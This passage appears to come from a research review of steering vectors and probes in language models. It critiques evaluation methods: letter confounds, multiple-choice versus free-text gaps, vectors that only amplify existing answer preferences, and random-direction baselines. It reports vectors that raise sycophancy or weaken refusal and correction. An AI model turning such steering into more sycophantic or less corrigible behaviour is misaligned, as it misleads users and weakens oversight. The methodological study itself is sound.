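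The 96.3% is less surprising than it looks, because the subspace consists of the directions to which the letters' scores are most sensitive, and a modest change outside it can hardly affect those scores. The 15.4% is more informative. A random direction would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so small a subspace, so the vector meant to represent social norms points towards the letters far more than expected by chance. A vector of the same length made only from the gradients moved the answers about twice as far along the old letters as the original did (0.417 against 0.215).

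Without its letter part, the vector moved the answers by 0.006 along the meaning, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, so removing that part did not uncover a hidden vector for the meaning.

### Tests in which steering followed the meaning

Qwen2.5 was the main exception. It followed the meaning in the 108-condition test, though it had followed the letters at 75% depth when the options were labelled A, B and C in fixed rows. The labels may explain the difference, because Qwen2.5's letter effect fell from 2.7 logits with A/B/C to 0.4 with numbers.

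Gao and colleagues also used MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma, Llama and Mistral followed the letters more than the meaning under all five new letterings, and Qwen followed the meaning more under all five. Skill at the task doesn't explain this difference on its own. Without steering, Qwen answered 61% to 83% of the questions correctly and Mistral 36% to 45%, but Gemma, which followed the letters most strongly, scored 64% to 67%.

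On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average result was the opposite. Under all five new letterings, the vector moved the answers towards the right meaning by 7 to 20 percentage points, always further than it moved them towards the old letters. This difference may have as much to do with the layer as with the task. Gao and colleagues had chosen middle layers for this dataset (layer 16 of 32 in Llama and Mistral), and the NormBank vector also followed the meaning when applied halfway up the model. The pairs were also less closely matched, because they compared different actions rather than one action in two contexts. Testing both datasets at the same layers would show which difference matters.

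When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the published refusal and hallucination vectors for Llama 2 kept between 94% and 110% of their effect on the answer matching the behaviour. A push towards a letter therefore cannot explain the vectors' average success, although it could still affect individual questions, as Tan and colleagues found. The sycophancy vector did not reliably shift the answers under the original lettering, so there was no effect to check.

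An effect that persists under every re-lettering may still not be specific to the behaviour, because re-lettering controls for a push towards a letter but not for a loss of confidence.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and B. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes multiple choice as a convenient test that does not represent real use, where steering must last through a whole reply. Joschka Braun notes in his thesis that researchers have studied steering far less in free text than in multiple choice.

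Panickssery and colleagues tested both. For most behaviours they removed the options from the questions, let the model write its own reply, and had GPT-4 score how strongly the reply showed the behaviour. These are their results for Llama 2 7B Chat, without steering and with the vector added once:

| Behaviour | Probability of the matching answer | Score of the written reply, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
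| Refusal | 0.74 → 0.89 | 4.62 → 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 1.26 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.65 → 4.38 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 → 0.90 | 3.28 → 3.84 |
| Accepting correction | 0.64 → 0.91 | 2.82 → 4.70 |

For refusal, steering clearly succeeds on the multiple-choice test but not in the written replies. For sycophancy and immediate rewards, steering has effects in the replies that the multiple-choice test misses. A researcher who used only A/B questions would have misjudged three of these five vectors.

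Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison for three of the behaviours, using the published vectors and both sizes of Llama 2. Three newer language models scored 918 replies, and the 180 scores checked against blind human ratings agreed closely with them (a correlation of 0.93). The refusal vector again had a large effect on A/B questions, at 2.8 logits in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger, but it changed the score of the written replies by −0.13 points out of 10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sycophancy vector had no positive effect on A/B questions but raised the score of the written replies by 1.11 points.

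The comparison is limited because the vector was stronger for the written replies, with a multiplier of 2 instead of 1, and because the averages hide differences between the models. The hallucination vector raised the score by 2.72 points in the larger model but by only 0.29 in the smaller one, where the effect could be zero. The refusal result may also be partly a ceiling effect, since one of the three judges found no change in the refusal replies, as would happen if the models already refused those requests outright.

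The refusal vector kept its effect when A and B were swapped, so a preference for one letter cannot explain the result. The vector evidently moved the model towards the answer that describes a refusal without making it refuse more often in its own words. Swapping the letters and checking written replies are therefore separate tests, and a vector can pass one and fail the other.

The disagreement extends beyond Llama 2. Raj tested four models, with vectors that far outperformed random ones on A/B questions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score written replies from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average score rose from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score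 from 1.86 to about 2.08, which suggests that the disturbance from the vector, rather than its direction, made the replies less accurate.

### A vector averaged over all letterings

If a fixed lettering puts the letter into the vector, varying the lettering should take it out. Gao and colleagues made a vector under each of the six assignments of A, B and C, averaged the six, and scaled the result to the length of the original vector. They then repeated the 108-condition test. The figures below are the effect along the letter minus the effect along the meaning, so a negative number means that the meaning had more influence:

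| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.67 | +0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.82 | −0.86 |

The letter lost influence in every model, and only Mistral still followed it more than the meaning. On the usual test, which keeps the original lettering, the averaged vector's effect was only 1.26 logits, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. Researchers who choose vectors by that score would therefore prefer the original, which mostly pushes towards a letter. But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the averaged vector had the larger effect, 3.91 against 2.85 on that test's own scale.

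The remedy has been tried only on the letterings that went into the average, so it was likely to succeed there. The better result with whole words is stronger evidence, because no vector was made from prompts in that format, but it could reflect the words more than the norms. Gao and colleagues made another vector from prompts that contained just a label, such as "expected", with no scenario or options. It scored 2.62 on the same test, almost as high as the original vector.

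They also checked whether steering helped the models distinguish between scenarios. In the boat example, a better judge of norms would favour "expected" more strongly for the chef than for the engineer. Neither the original nor the averaged vector made the models rank such pairs correctly more often than random vectors did. Across four ways of writing the answers, the average results changed by between −0.2 and −1.5 percentage points. The vectors made "expected" more likely for both the chef and the engineer, which in signal detection terms changes the criterion without increasing sensitivity. A constant vector can do better, as the one that Macar and colleagues trained for Gemma did.

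## A vector for correct answers that favours whichever answer was already likelier

A vector can have the same effect however the answers are lettered and still not do what its name suggests. Suppose researchers build a vector for correct answers, and steering with it makes correct answers more likely. The model may already have leaned towards most of those answers, and the vector may have strengthened whichever preference the model already had. Manjiang Yu, Hongji Li and colleagues argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this is the usual case, and that directions researchers label "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" mostly follow how likely each answer already was.

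### The mass of an answer

A model can give the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and a page of reasoning that ends in "Paris" all count as one answer. Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that give an answer its basin, and their total probability its mass:

m(a) = sum of P(y) over every continuation y that gives answer a

They compare two answers to the same question by the log ratio of their masses, log [m(a) / m(b)]. If the only possible replies are two single tokens, such as "yes" and "no", this is the logit difference D.

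For maths problems, the researchers estimated each answer's probability by sampling up to 128 replies per question and counting the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they tried every assignment of options to letters, averaged each option's logits and turned the averages into probabilities. The averaging keeps a general preference for the letter B from affecting which option counts as likelier.

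The hypothesis covers both reading activations and changing them. Before the model answers, its activations should show how concentrated the probability mass is across the possible answers, measured by the sum of the squared masses. This sum is the chance that two independent replies agree, which is 0.5 for an even two-way choice and 0.82 for a 90–10 split. After an answer, the activations should show, along one direction shared by all questions, how much mass that answer has compared with other answers to the same question.

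For steering, let G(a) be the logarithm of an answer's mass after the intervention divided by its mass before. Then

log [m′(a) / m′(b)] = log [m(a) / m(b)] + G(a) − G(b)

This equation holds by definition. The hypothesis adds the prediction that if a vector points towards greater mass, G is larger for whichever answer started with more mass. In the simplest version, k is above 1 in the equation D′ = kD + b + e, which is the opposite of the pull towards zero in the injection experiments. Neither effect can flip a two-way answer.

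### One vector with opposite effects

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B before its training as an assistant. They used two multiple-choice datasets, BBQ, which tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups, and SafetyBench. For each dataset they made one vector in the usual way, by subtracting the activations at the last token of a wrong option from those at the last token of a correct option.

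They added the vector just before the answer and at each position from which the model predicted the answer's next token, at strengths from 0 to 0.10. They then measured the change in each option's average log-probability per token. They grouped the test questions by which answer had the higher probability before steering, with 100 questions in each group for BBQ and 300 for SafetyBench.

The answer that started out likelier gained more than the other, both on questions where it was correct and on questions where it was wrong. This happened on both datasets, although the vector was the same for both groups of questions. The paper plots the changes as curves but doesn't give their sizes as numbers, so its evidence is mainly about their direction.

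The coupling between a starting value and a change can imitate a pull towards zero, but it cannot explain this result because it would make the leading answer gain less. Yu and colleagues also used the letters to determine which answer started ahead and the text of the options to measure the change, so a chance error in one measurement would not automatically appear in the other.

The choice of training questions is a bigger concern. Yu and colleagues built both vectors only from questions on which the correct answer already led. On those questions, "correct minus wrong" is the same as "likelier minus less likely", so the training data could not separate the two. Most researchers would also include questions on which the wrong answer led. If the correct answer led on 80% of the questions and all the gaps were equally large, the part of the vector due to likelihood would shrink to 60% of its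 size (0.8 − 0.2), while a part specific to correctness would keep its full size. The test therefore shows that a vector for correct answers can follow likelihood under conditions that make this especially probable.

Yu and colleagues also built vectors from questions where the wrong answer was likelier, still subtracting wrong from correct. In two-dimensional plots for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, these vectors pointed the opposite way from the original ones on all three datasets tested. But the plots show only the two directions in which the data vary most, and the vectors could still agree in some of the thousands of others. Steering with both kinds of vector on the same questions would be a better test.

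Questions on which one answer was already much likelier gave longer and more consistent differences, and vectors made from them steered more strongly. Much of that advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues gave the vectors equal length. A dataset on which the model is already confident can therefore produce a vector that seems to steer better just because it is longer.

### When most questions start on the correct side

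Strengthening existing preferences looks like added truthfulness whenever the model is usually right to begin with. Take 100 two-way questions and let D be the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The model starts at +1 on 80 questions and at −1 on the other 20. One vector doubles every D, which requires no information about which answer is correct. Another adds 0.6 in favour of the correct answer on every question:

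| Questions | Before | After doubling D | After adding 0.6 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with the correct answer ahead | 73.1% (D = +1) | 88.1% (+2) | 83.2% (+1.6) |
| 20 with the wrong answer ahead | 26.9% (D = −1) | 11.9% (−2) | 40.1% (−0.4) |
| All 100 | 63.9% (average D +0.6) | 72.8% (+1.2) | 74.6% (+1.2) |

The percentages are the average probability of the correct answer. Both vectors raise the average D by exactly 0.6, and their overall percentages are less than two points apart. Only the row for the 20 questions shows that doubling D made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

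If the model already prefers the correct answer on a share p of the questions, and the vector strengthens every preference by g, the average shift towards the correct answer is (2p − 1)g. This is 0.6g for p = 0.8 and zero for p = 0.5. When p is below 0.5, the same vector seems to make the model less truthful. A share of 80% is realistic. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports that, before any intervention, Qwen3 4B was right 85.9% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 76.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options.

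To separate the two effects, researchers can average the shifts on the two sides with equal weight. In the example, doubling gives +1 and −1, which average to zero, while the vector that favours the correct answer gives +0.6 on both sides. The same calculation separates a behaviour from a letter. It works only if the questions on both sides start equally far from zero, so with real data researchers also need to match questions by the size of D.

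Counting how often the correct answer is the likelier one would also expose the doubling, since that figure stays at 80%. But many studies report average probabilities instead. Panickssery and colleagues did so for Llama 2, and in the five behaviours compared earlier, the matching answer already had an average probability between 0.64 and 0.81. If the matching answer was already the likelier one on most of those questions, strengthening the likelier answer could have raised the scores by itself, and swapping the letters would not have revealed this.

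If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, doubling D gives users a real improvement, raising the share of correct answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Halving the temperature would have exactly the same effect, so the improvement is not evidence of a direction for truth.

Lee also provides a steering experiment with the results split by starting side. Lee asked models a multiple-choice question and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The vector was the average difference between activations on right answers that the model kept and right answers that it abandoned. In Qwen3 4B, when the model had to answer without reasoning first, steering had these effects:

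| First answer | Changed after the objection, no steering | Changed after the objection, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 13.8% | 1.5% |

The vector made the model keep nearly every answer, right or wrong, when users pushed back, and accuracy did not change. A study that looked only at right answers would have reported that the vector completely fixed the model's tendency to cave in to users. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect, so the result was specific to this vector.

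Whether accuracy stays unchanged depends on how many questions the model starts out getting right. Steering kept 6.1 of every 100 right answers from becoming wrong and 12.3 of every 100 wrong answers from being corrected. These effects cancel when the model starts out right on 66.8% of questions, and Qwen3 4B started at about 66% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. With the same rates on ARC-Challenge, where it started at 85.9%, steering would have seemed to improve accuracy by about 3.5 points.

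Lee then tried applying the vector only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy in Qwen3 4B by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the experimenter told the system which answers were right, so the larger gain depended on information that the vector did not supply.

Models that reason at length show a similar asymmetry. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering towards confidence made models less likely to recover from a wrong answer, and about as likely, or slightly more likely, to keep a right one, compared with no steering. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested directions for correct reasoning on 512 arithmetic problems and counted improved and worsened outcomes separately. Steering improved some outcomes and worsened others, with no consistent gain in correct final answers.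 Steering at more points mainly increased the number of worsened outcomes.

The split could also help explain an older result. Tan and colleagues found that on some datasets a vector moved almost half of the questions the wrong way, and the answer letters explained only some of this variation. If a vector strengthens existing preferences, the questions that moved the wrong way should be those on which the non-matching answer started ahead. Sorting their questions by which answer started ahead would test this.

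### Probes trained only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues' other evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They trained probes to score correct answers above wrong ones, using either pairs in which the correct answer had more mass or pairs in which it had less. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, they report that the probes' ranking reversed in the second case. A probe labelled "correct" could score wrong answers higher on new questions.

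Their results on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, are less dramatic. A probe chose one of 128 sampled replies to each of 188 new questions. It chose a correct reply 78.7% of the time after training on pairs in which the correct answer was more likely, and 70.7% after training on pairs in which it was less likely. This drop falls short of a reversal, but it doesn't refute the account, because when all 128 replies to a question are correct, even a probe that prefers unlikely answers will choose a correct one.

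The two kinds of pair also differ in the size of the gap between the answers. In the first kind, the correct answer appeared in about 108 replies on average and the wrong answer in one. In the second kind, the wrong answer appeared in about 102 and the correct answer in about 26. Yu and colleagues found that larger gaps make better probes, so some of the eight-point difference may come from the size of the gap.

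Their most striking experiment removed correct answers from the training data altogether. They trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the likelier one as the target, and then let the probes choose among all the options of new questions. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the top choice was correct:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, text baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, text baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
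|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

The probes picked correct answers even though their training data contained none. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, they were right 78.0% of the time, close to the 79.4% for probes trained on the pairs with the largest gaps in mass. A probe's success at picking correct answers is therefore poor evidence that it has learned correctness itself.

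The 28-point gap between the probes and the baseline for Qwen2.5 7B comes partly from measuring the same model's preferences in two ways. The baseline ranks the options by the average log-probability of their text, which depends on wording as well as meaning. The probes learned from the probability masses in the model's choices between lettered options. They may therefore not have found more than the model's own answers would show.

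The experiment also doesn't show why one wrong answer is likelier than another. If the question is which gas plants take in, a model will probably give "oxygen" a higher probability than "granite" because oxygen is a gas. A probe trained on pairs like this could learn how well an answer fits the question, and the correct answer usually fits best.

### What an answer's likelihood contains

A direction that follows which answer the model already favours can still carry information about which answer is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether conclusions followed from premises and answered "yes" every time. Half the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. But the margin between "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where guessing gives 0.5. A constant correction for the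 bias towards "yes" raised the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 50.0% to 81.0%.

A vector that strengthens margins therefore acts on something the model represents, but this may be the model's prediction of the truth rather than the truth itself. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found that, in three models that checked arithmetic, changing a small subspace of activations could correct wrong answers. That would normally count as finding a representation of arithmetic truth. On new problems, however, a probe on that subspace identified the model's prediction perfectly but the true answer only at chance. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, where a fixed probe's output changed with whichever answer the model kept.

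Defenders of truth directions can accept all of this. Activations can represent only what the model has computed, so when the model gets a question wrong, it presumably represents the wrong answer as true. A vector that strengthened the model's belief would favour that wrong answer, as Yu and colleagues' vectors did. Splitting their results by which answer started out likelier rules out a vector that favours the correct answer regardless of what the model believes. The split doesn't distinguish belief from likelihood, because on most questions the answer the model believes is also the one it finds likelier.

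Comparing several answers to the same question comes closer to separating correctness from likelihood. *Inside-Out* (2025) argues that a probe which classifies single answers may only be registering uncertainty, and recommends testing whether it ranks the correct answer first among the candidates for one question. Such tests have given mixed results. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question for 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. On questions with both right and wrong replies, their probe scored 0.650 at ranking right replies above wrong ones in Qwen3 14B, while counting how often each answer occurred scored 0.637. In Ministral 3 8B, the probe scored 0.637 and counting scored 0.669. The same probes had scored as high as 0.948 on all replies together, mainly because they distinguished questions the model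 knew from those it didn't.

Earlier results on Mistral 7B suggest the opposite. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a probe chose among 30 replies to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer, including those it mostly got wrong. A probe that tracked only how likely each answer was would have chosen the common wrong answer again, so this one must have used other information. However, probes in the same paper rarely did better than the output logits on datasets they weren't trained on.

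For steering, the nearest thing to a direct comparison is in Marks and Tegmark (2023), *The Geometry of Truth*. They built directions from true and false statements, and another from likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with truth. They then steered Llama 2 models while asking whether translations of Spanish words were true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as a real truth, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions made by subtracting averages:

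| Source of the direction | False towards "true" | True towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities, with their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The likelihood direction alone produced more than half of the truth direction's effect in both columns. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 on these translations, so a direction for either should work. On datasets where likely statements tended to be false, probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance, which is good evidence that the models represent something about truth besides plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark steered only on the translations. Steering with each direction on true but improbable statements would show whether the truth direction's extra effect comes from truth.

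## Learned directions compared with random ones

Researchers more often compare a learned direction with random ones than with another meaningful direction, such as the likelihood direction that Marks and Tegmark compared with their truth direction. They apply the random directions in the same way as the learned one and measure how far the answers move. If random directions move the answers about as far as the learned one does, the result comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with what the learned direction represents.

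### How to draw random directions, and how many

A random direction is made by drawing each of its numbers from a bell curve and scaling the result to the length of the learned vector. Every direction is equally likely, and nearly all are almost perpendicular to the learned one. The cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in an activation. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096, this is 0.016. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a spread of about 0.02 in Qwen3 4B. Its random directions had no systematic effect on how often models declined to answer, though this control comes from a single run.

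One random direction is not enough as a control, because its effect can be large by chance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model towards stories with more social events, such as changes in the relations between characters. Their single random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.58 percentage points in one comparison and 7.81 in another. The learned direction still did better. Generating 100 stories per condition made the estimate for that one random direction more precise, but it didn't show how much random directions differ from one another, so another draw could have made the gap several points wider or narrower.

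Testing many random directions gives both an average effect and a spread. A direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so effects that reverse with the sign cancel in the average, leaving the effect of the disturbance regardless of its direction. The spread shows how far a random direction can move the answer by chance. A learned direction has to exceed both the average and this chance variation.

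An empirical p-value measures this by ranking. If B random directions are drawn and r of them do at least as well as the learned one, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

The p-value calculation counts the learned direction as one more draw alongside the random ones. If the direction's content didn't matter, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so with 20 random directions it would rank first by chance once in 21 times. A test with 20 random directions therefore can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the effect.

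| Random directions | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correcting for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

The last column matters because three comparisons give three chances of a lucky result. The Holm correction, a common remedy, multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) began *SteerCheck* with 100 directions in each of three comparisons, but used 320 after realising that no vector could meet their threshold of 0.01. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses 1,000 draws for a similar test and reaches a p-value of 0.001.

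Nobody appears to have counted how many steering papers report a random-direction baseline. The nearest audits cover other questions. *Position* (2026) examines the assumptions behind causal claims in ten interpretability papers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), language models rated 186 claims for overstatement, and the share rated overstated ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Without a count of baselines, we can't say how often learned directions would fail the test, because researchers who never ran it couldn't report a failure.

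### Bias scores that any disturbance lowers

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B away from four kinds of cognitive bias: errors of judgment (such as anchoring on an irrelevant number), choices that depend on the order of presentation, social stereotypes, and a tendency to pick the first option in a list. Each vector was the average difference between activations on prompts that encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut and on prompts that warned against it. Subtracting the vectors lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% at the best settings.

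In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with 100 random directions of the same length, using 50 questions for each kind of bias:

| Bias | Model | Change with learned direction | Average change with random directions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.628 |
| Judgment | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 | 0.870 |
| Order of presentation | Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 | 0.187 |
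| Order of presentation | Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 | 0.451 |
| Stereotypes | Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 | 0.370 |
| Stereotypes | Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 | 0.837 |
| First option | Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 | 0.508 |
| First option | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 | 0.942 |

None of the eight differences between learned and random directions is statistically significant, and in three of them the random directions did slightly better. On average, the random directions produced 94% of the learned directions' reduction. Effects that reverse with the direction's sign cancel in this average, so nearly all of the improvement came from the disturbance itself.

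Huang and colleagues partly accept this reading. They call the result consistent with a general perturbation, but also write that the learned directions consistently did better and that their tests lacked the power to confirm it. The advantage was not consistent, given the three reversals. They used t-tests rather than the ranking above, and they are right that a non-significant difference does not prove equality, but the remaining advantage is small whatever its p-value. Vectors learned for one kind of bias also worked almost as well on the other kinds, lowering the score by 0.13, compared with 0.14 on the kind they were learned for.

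The scoring rules help explain why any disturbance would lower measured bias. On the stereotype questions, an answer counts as biased only if it makes a definite judgment that the text does not support, so a model too confused to make one looks unbiased. The comparison with random directions used a steering strength of 1.5. In a preliminary test, strengths of 1.0 and above cut accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to zero. The damage depends on the model and layer. Qwen still answered 60% correctly at a strength of 2.2 in its first layer.

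Huang and colleagues report that Llama kept its general abilities, but they measured those abilities at an intervention strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, so this result does not show whether Llama keeps its abilities at those strengths.

### A stereotype score that falls when the model answers less

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, ran the random-direction test on BBQ, a social-bias benchmark. Their learned direction was the average difference between activations on stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. For questions about age, it lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.030, while 20 random directions changed it by +0.002 ± 0.007. The p-value of 0.048 is only just below 0.05 because 20 random directions cannot give a smaller one. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, the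 learned direction's effect was more than four standard deviations from the random average.

For questions about religion, Li and colleagues report p = 0.200 and conclude that the learned direction was indistinguishable from random. They add that without this check they would have reported an effect that wasn't there. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of random directions. It cannot have been 20, because the nearest possible p-values would then be 4/21 (0.190) and 5/21 (0.238). With 19, p = 0.200 means that three random directions did at least as well as the learned one. With four, 0.200 is the smallest possible p-value, so it could occur even if the effect were large.

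The age result has a different problem. Every BBQ question offers "unknown" as a third answer. In the ambiguous version of a question, the text doesn't settle who the answer is, and "unknown" is correct. The bias score for these questions is

score = share answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

where "answered" means that the model named a person or group. A model that always says "unknown" scores zero. Steering can therefore lower the score by making the model answer less often, even if its answers are as stereotyped as before.

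For example, steering Qwen2.5 7B on the religion questions lowered the score from 0.075 to 0.072, a slight apparent improvement, because the model answered fewer questions. The share it answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so the share of those answers that were stereotyped must have risen, from about 54% to 57%. The score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. A second score, which covers questions where the text gives the answer and excludes "unknown" replies, fell in only eight.

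In six categories, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of the settled ones, where "unknown" is wrong because the text gives the answer. In one settled question about religion, the gap between the log-probabilities of the most and least likely answers shrank from 17.4 to 3.4, and "unknown" went from least likely to most likely. This looks like the loss of confidence seen in some injection experiments, except that here it makes a third answer more likely.

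Comparing a learned direction with random ones does not reveal this confound. In another comparison on the age questions, a random direction changed neither the stereotype rate nor the use of "unknown" by more than 0.001. The learned direction lowered the stereotype rate by 7.9 percentage points. Extra "unknown" answers accounted for a fall of 10.8 points, and a rise in stereotyping among the remaining answers offset 2.9 of them. The learned direction therefore had an effect that random ones lacked, but it lowered the stereotype rate by making the model answer "unknown" more often.

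A prompt instruction can have the same effect without steering. When Li and colleagues told Qwen to abstain if unsure, its use of "unknown" on ambiguous age questions rose from 2.1% to 23.4% and its stereotype rate fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. They also built directions from the gradients of the answers' scores. On new questions in all 11 categories, such a direction lowered the use of "unknown" by 0.5 points, while the ordinary direction raised it by 7.1. Among the remaining answers, the gradient direction reduced stereotyping by 1.6 points and the ordinary one by 0.4.

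The problem does not affect every model or setting. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering barely changed the use of "unknown" in most categories, and the score for settled questions fell in all six categories that Li and colleagues tested. In five of the six, however, the score ended further from zero than it started, with the answers now leaning against the stereotype, so a lower score does not always mean less bias. Across 99 combinations of settings, extra "unknown" answers typically explained 4% of the change in the stereotype rate. They explained more than half of it in 17% of the combinations and more than all of it in 11%.

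### What a random direction should have in common with the learned one

A random direction is a fair control only if it disturbs the model about as much as the learned one does. Researchers have tried to ensure this by matching four quantities.

Most studies give the random directions the same length as the learned vector. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Emilio Ferrara argues that this "systematically understates the control". A model's activations vary mostly within a small part of the activation space, and later layers respond mainly to changes there. A random direction lies almost entirely outside that part, so at equal length it does less damage and makes the learned direction look more special than it is.

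In the BBQ experiments, giving directions the same length does not make the interventions the same size. Li and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1 and then subtracted a multiple of the activation's component along it, so at a given strength the size of the change depends on how much of the activation already lies along the direction. For a random direction in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 numbers per activation, this component is about one-sixtieth of the activation's length. A strength of 1 removes exactly that component. Li and colleagues used 8, which overshoots and changes the activation by about 13% of its length. Activations can have a much larger component along a direction made from the model's own activations, which produces a much larger change. The random directions may have had so little effect partly because they hardly altered the activations.

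**Covariance.** Random directions can also follow the pattern in which the numbers in an activation vary together. Luo and colleagues did this in two ways. One was to draw directions only from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most. The other was to rebuild the steering vector from its original pairs of texts after shuffling the labels:

shuffled vector = average of (± dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and a coin toss decides its sign. The shuffled vectors average zero, and their covariance is proportional to the spread of the pair differences. They therefore tend to lie in the same directions as the differences used to compute the learned vector, but without the consistent labels that gave that vector its meaning.

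**Disruption of unrelated outputs.** Even two directions from the same region can disturb the model to different degrees. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. They measured the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the next token stay the same and grows as they move apart. For small interventions,

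KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where v is the direction, c its strength, and F a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Because the divergence grows with the square of the strength, a random direction that causes a tenth of the learned vector's disruption at equal length has to be about 3.2 times as long to cause the same amount.

**Measured impact.** Ferrara's preferred control adjusts a random direction, at the same place in the model, until its measured downstream effect equals that of the intervention under test. This is hard in practice. Of the eight open models he studied, he matched the effect in one, overshot in a second and used directions of length 1 in the other six. The imperfect matching did not affect his conclusion, because no model could detect whether he had altered its computation, so there was no positive result for the control to explain. It would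 matter for positive results such as those from Qwen3-VL, which reported concept injections far more often than it reported random directions of the same relative strength.

In a steering experiment, impact matching also needs a measure of impact that is separate from the answer under study. If researchers adjusted random directions until they moved that answer as far as the learned vector did, the two would show the same effect by construction. Ferrara avoids this by matching the disturbance and testing the model's report about it.

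### Why shuffled labels are a hard test

Luo and colleagues tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. It raised the logit difference in favour of the true answer by 4.23 on average over 128 questions. They compared it with 960 random directions, all adjusted to the same disruption of neutral prompts:

| Random directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Directions that beat the learned vector | Directions with a cosine above 0.5 to the learned vector |
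|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Drawn from the eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions drawn from the whole space still raised the logit difference by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the learned vector's effect of 4.23. Any effect that depends on the sign should cancel in that average, so the 1.12 is a default shift of the kind that disturbance alone produces, and reporting only the 4.23 would have hidden it.

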